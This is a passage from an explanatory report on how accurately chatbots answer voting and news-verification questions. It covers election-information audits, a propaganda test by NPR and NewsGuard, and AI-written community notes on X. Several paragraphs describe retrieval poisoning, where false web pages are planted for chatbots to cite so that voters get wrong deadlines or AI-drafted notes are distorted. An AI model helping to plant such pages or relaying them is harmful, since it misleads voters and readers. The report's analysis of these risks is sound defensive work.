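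The sum in this case was small, but a company gives the same chatbot to all its customers. If 1,000 people had received the same answer and lost the same amount, the damages would have been about $651,000. Most people wouldn't go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so customers would bear much of that loss.

### Wrong answers to voters

If a chatbot's wrong answer causes someone to miss an election, that vote cannot be recovered. Several tests have examined what chatbots tell voters about the 2026 US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the largest, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned. It covers seven AI products and more than 150,000 answers about 63 closely fought races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search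 suggestions.

In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were outdated or wrong about a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude listed registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, which McQue (2026) brought to a wider audience through the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

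The 5.9% figure is the better guide to harm. If 100,000 voters each asked one such question, about 5,900 would get an answer that could make them miss a step in voting. Many of them would see the right date elsewhere, so far fewer would lose their vote. The harm also falls unevenly. The products refused, failed or gave no answer 32% of the time when asked voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

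ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) used a different method and got similar results. It judged 12% of English answers capable of misleading voters and another 16% accurate but missing something useful. The models again differed widely, with GPT-5.5 giving accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Muse Spark also gave the wrong date for Election Day twice. For an example outside the United States, Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* cites research before a Scottish election in May 2026 in which chatbots answered 34% of questions wrongly.

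None of these tests involved an adversary, and an adversary would have few ways to interfere with a private conversation. The voter writes the question, so an outsider can't reword it, but an outsider can put false pages where the chatbot will find them. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of more than 3,000 AI-written voter guides. Errors often arose because the chatbots cited websites with incorrect information, and those sites also seemed to be partly AI-generated. The sites' owners may only have wanted traffic, but someone could publish similar pages to give voters in one district the wrong deadline.

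### Asking a chatbot whether the news is true

The two kinds of failure are linked because people increasingly use chatbots to check what they read. A false story that gets past a platform's detector may reach a reader who then asks a chatbot about it.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. NPR turned each story into a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, researchers put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

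The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, where NPR counted a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The summaries that some search engines place above their results did worse than either. Llama 3.1 did far worse on the "why" questions in the earlier quiz test, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly.

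About 45 of the roughly 180 answers, a quarter, failed to correct the reader. NPR included muddled answers in that count. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful links. Both points are fair and suggest that the failure rate for everyday news questions is lower.

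This audit involves a real adversary, since governments or their allies spread the stories on purpose. But they used a large volume of articles and posts, and no one searched for wording that would mislead a particular chatbot. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. This is consistent with planted material misleading chatbots, but stories with little reliable coverage would produce the same pattern.

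On the hypothetical platform, 2,350 false posts got past the detector after authors reworded half of them. If readers asked a chatbot about each one and it failed on a quarter, independently of the detector, about 590 would get past both. The real number could be higher because the failures are unlikely to be independent. NPR describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A detector that checks claims against evidence would struggle with the same stories.

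Chatbots may also be weakening the other safeguard. Research described by Indicator found that requests for community notes, new notes and ratings all fell within three months of X launching Grok, a chatbot that users can ask to check a post. The researchers could not show that Grok caused the decline. If it did, some readers are now getting private answers instead of corrections that everyone can see.

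The notes now depend heavily on language models. Indicator counted the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026 and found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of them. Some of these programs search the web before they write, so a planted page could distort both the answer one reader gets in private and the draft of a note meant for everyone who sees the post. No such case has been documented so far, and a note still needs the approval of people who usually disagree.
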